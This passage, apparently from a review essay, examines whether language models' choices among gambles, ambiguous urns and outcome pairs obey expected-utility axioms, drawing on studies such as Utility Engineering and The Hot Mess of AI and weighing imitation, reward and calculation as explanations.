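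All the models' choices were less like the maximizer's when the models were given a list of past payoffs instead of stated odds. The shift was large for the conversational models and moderate for the best reasoning models. Many models' choices moved back toward the maximizer's when the list was longer.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. To test independence, they asked models to choose between two lotteries and then between mixtures of each with a third lottery, and counted the reversals. Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that did not.

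This experiment doesn't test Omohundro's prediction, because Tak and colleagues told the models in the independence prompts to maximize their monetary gain. Those prompts therefore measure how well a model pursues a goal that someone has given it. The example that the paper prints also can't distinguish Allais's view from Savage's. One option is a 67% chance of $30 and otherwise $10, and the other is a 67% chance of $20 and otherwise $10. The first has a larger prize and is otherwise identical, so both men would choose it.

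A different experiment in the same paper is more informative because its prompts gave no goal. Models chose between a sure sum and a gamble whose average payoff was 5% to 15% higher or lower. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B switched from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure sum. The probability weights the researchers fitted to its choices were close to the stated probabilities, whereas the Allais pattern requires distorted weights. But when a prompt asked the model to act mildly afraid, it never chose the gamble, so its maximizing behaviour was a default that a prompt could override.

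Other studies found that models chose more like people or departed from the axioms in different ways. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, reports that prospect theory often predicts models' choices, including those of reasoning models, when risks are described in verbal scenarios. The five models in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) distorted probabilities more than people did in a gambling task. They treated unlikely events as even less likely, while people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments gave small chances too much weight. A LessWrong post, *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, tested four models for the inconsistency of Yudkowsky's Las Vegas gambler. The models chose one bet but put a higher price on the other in 48% of cases at the lowest reasoning settings and 31% at the highest.

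These findings can all be right. Ge and colleagues' gambles look like arithmetic exercises, and reasoning models treat them that way, but questions involving a price or a story don't prompt the same calculation.

Newer models are not necessarily closer to maximizing their average payoff, even in simple gambles. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the guaranteed number of tokens that a model values as much as a gamble. When the tokens were for Claude Opus 5 itself, attaching a GPU cost lowered that number by about half a token. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 showed no reliable change. Opus 5 did not violate the axioms, because expected utility allows an agent to be more cautious when different things are at stake. But an agent that maximized its average number of tokens would not have changed.

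### Unknown odds

The results for Ellsberg's problem point the other way. Like the models in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, most of the models that Tak and colleagues tested chose an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls over one with an unknown mix nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. Qwen3-4B still showed substantial ambiguity aversion with reasoning switched on. The conversational version of Olmo 3 looked neutral, but only because it mostly chose urns by their position in the list.

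However, Tak and colleagues' prompts do not quite establish the Ellsberg pattern. The bet in their sample prompt pays only if the ball is red, so a model that expects few red balls in the unknown urn can choose the known urn without violating the axioms. To find a violation, a researcher must also offer the bet on black. *Behavioral Economics of AI* avoids this problem because it used Ellsberg's questions about both colours.

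A model can also appear ambiguity-averse because of how it breaks ties. If it considers red and black equally likely in the unknown urn, it should be indifferent between the urns. But if the prompt allows only one choice, it has to pick one, and it may always pick the known urn. Ellsberg's remedy, making the odds in the known urn slightly worse, would rule this out. A model that still chose the known urn, whether it was betting on red or black, would be giving up some chance of winning to avoid ambiguity.

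Current models give the usual human answer, but until someone runs that test on them, we can't say that they would pay for it.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether a single utility function could summarize a model's preferences in general, not only among gambles for money. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering A or B. They repeated the comparisons with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

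They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has average utility μₓ and variance σₓ², and y likewise, then:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the gap between the averages into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%. Averages of 1.0 and 0.4, with variances of 0.5 each, give Φ(0.6), or about 73%. The researchers fit the averages and variances to the recorded choices, then check them against choices left out of the fitting.

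The fit improved as models scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge that Mazeika and colleagues used to measure capability. Circular preferences also became rarer. In the largest models, they appeared in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% if each choice were made by coin flip.

The study tested expected utility by including lotteries among the options and fitting utilities to them as it did for the other options. If $100 has a utility of 2 and nothing has a utility of 0, an even chance of $100 should have a utility of 1. The average gap between a lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility was smaller in more capable models. The gap also shrank with capability for events without stated odds, such as one party winning an election, where the model had to supply the probabilities itself. The correlation between this gap and exam scores was −0.68.

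This is the strongest support for Omohundro's predicted trend, because nobody told the models to maximize anything. It bears less directly on the Allais pattern. People who choose A and D have no circular preferences, so circularity can fall without the Allais pattern becoming less common. The average gap could also be small even if the gap is large near certainty, where Allais's choosers depart from the theory.

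The same paper also reports a trend in the opposite direction, with larger models fitting hyperbolic discounting better. In this human pattern, the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then choose the $100 when the 30 days are up. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve.

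Critics object that answers to such prompts depend on the format. If a model always answers "A", its answers contradict each other when the options are swapped, but averaging over both orders makes it appear to choose each outcome half the time, so it counts as indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues defend the averaging on the ground that human judgements also vary with framing, so a preference is sensibly recorded as a probability. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives them some support. In its tests, models favoured a position in the list only when the two portfolios were identical, so the habit was a harmless way of breaking ties. The conversational models that Ge and colleagues tested, however, chose according to order even when the gambles differed.

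*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) makes a more basic criticism, that no single ranking with random noise can account for a model's choices. Under a condition called strong stochastic transitivity, a model that usually picks x over y and y over z should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Every model tested broke this condition on every set of questions, even when the researchers held the prompt and the order fixed. The paper proposes that each model draws on several rankings.

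That conclusion assumes the same kind of noise for every option, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between options. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 2 for x and 0.1 for y and z. Their formula then predicts that the model will choose x over y 69% of the time, y over z almost always, and x over z only 84% of the time. The condition fails although there is only one ranking. The criticism therefore applies more clearly to simpler models of noise than to the one in *Utility Engineering*.

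It is harder to tell whether the fitted utilities guide what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of unseen choices, but the study reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour when it used the preferred outcomes as incentives. A utility function can summarize a model's answers to questionnaires even if the model does not act to maximize it.

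Consistency also doesn't carry over to every kind of question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), six models estimated how much a user would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function came close to reproducing the estimates. The models were guessing somebody else's preferences, but an AI agent that books flights will act on such guesses.

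### Failures in long tasks

If a capable agent maximizes expected utility, this should be visible in tasks that require it to pursue a goal over many steps. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied how models fail at such tasks. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models exam questions, safety questionnaires and, for some models, real software bugs to fix. Each model usually attempted each task at least 30 times.

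They split each model's error into squared bias and variance, here the mistakes that recur on every attempt and those that change from one attempt to the next. Their measure is the share that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

This share rose the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, even when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The effect of size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models failed less erratically than smaller ones on easy questions but somewhat more erratically on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to tend to cause something like industrial accidents and to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

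A rising share does not mean that a model is becoming more erratic overall. Take two invented models:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |

The larger model varies less and has a quarter of the smaller model's error. It still scores as more incoherent because its consistent mistakes have nearly disappeared, so variation makes up a larger share of its remaining error.

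The word "incoherence" also means something different here than in decision theory. A model that chose A and D in Allais's problem on every attempt would show no variance, yet it would violate the independence axiom every time. A maximizer that was indifferent between two options could choose differently on each attempt without violating any axiom. Hägele and colleagues also need a correct answer to measure bias, and Allais's questions don't have one. Their results bear on whether today's models pursue goals reliably, but they don't support or undermine the prediction that violations of the axioms will disappear.

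*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences in dedicated tasks and then observed the same models in strategic interactions. These preferences did not consistently predict the models' behaviour. Estimating preferences and decision errors together improved the predictions, although the researchers admit that the two are hard to tell apart, as they are in people.

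### Imitation, reward or calculation

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may learn to choose as people do. Payne explains his results this way, arguing that the language of a scenario carries its frame. Imitation would also explain why a prompt about fear stops a model from gambling, and perhaps why so many models avoid the unknown urn. It does not explain why GPT-5.1 chooses so differently from people when given plain gambles.

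*Behavioral Economics of AI* conjectures that newer models gave more human-like answers because developers had trained them on human feedback, which rewards responses people like. Olmo 3 allows a partial check because its developers publish versions from each stage of training. Ge and colleagues found no systematic change in its choices after the stage that teaches a model to favour preferred answers. This result covers one family of models and three pairs of gambles, so the conjecture may still hold for the models it describes, which are older than Olmo 3.

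Reinforcement learning might instead push models towards maximization. Developers use it to train reasoning models to get as many answers right as possible, and a model that raises its average score might learn to favour high averages in general. But the reasoning version of Olmo 3 already chose almost exactly like a payoff maximizer after training on worked examples, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was therefore not needed to produce this behaviour, unless the examples came from models trained that way.

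Calculation is the best-supported explanation. The same model, Qwen3-4B, followed average payoffs closely with its reasoning on but not with it off. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar result from 2024, in which models chose almost perfectly rationally when they wrote out their reasoning and sometimes ignored the probabilities when they did not. Ge and colleagues' conversational models often chose less like the maximizer when asked for a mathematical explanation than when asked for a single sentence. This seems to conflict with the other results, but the prompt asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, and a calculation that comes after the choice cannot improve it.

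Calculation would also explain the difference between the two paradoxes. In most gambles with stated odds, a model that multiplies prizes by probabilities finds that one option has a higher expected value. In Ellsberg's two-urn problem, the model either has no probability to use for the urn with the unknown mix, or assumes an even mix and gets a tie. Its training text can then influence the choice.

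If so, violations declined for a different reason from the one Omohundro proposed. Developers trained these models to solve problems, and more consistent choices among gambles seem to have come as a by-product. None of the models found a weakness in its own preferences and repaired it to avoid losses. An agent guarding against exploitation would have a reason to deal with ambiguity aversion too, whereas a model that merely calculates well will stop violating the axioms only where there is something to calculate.
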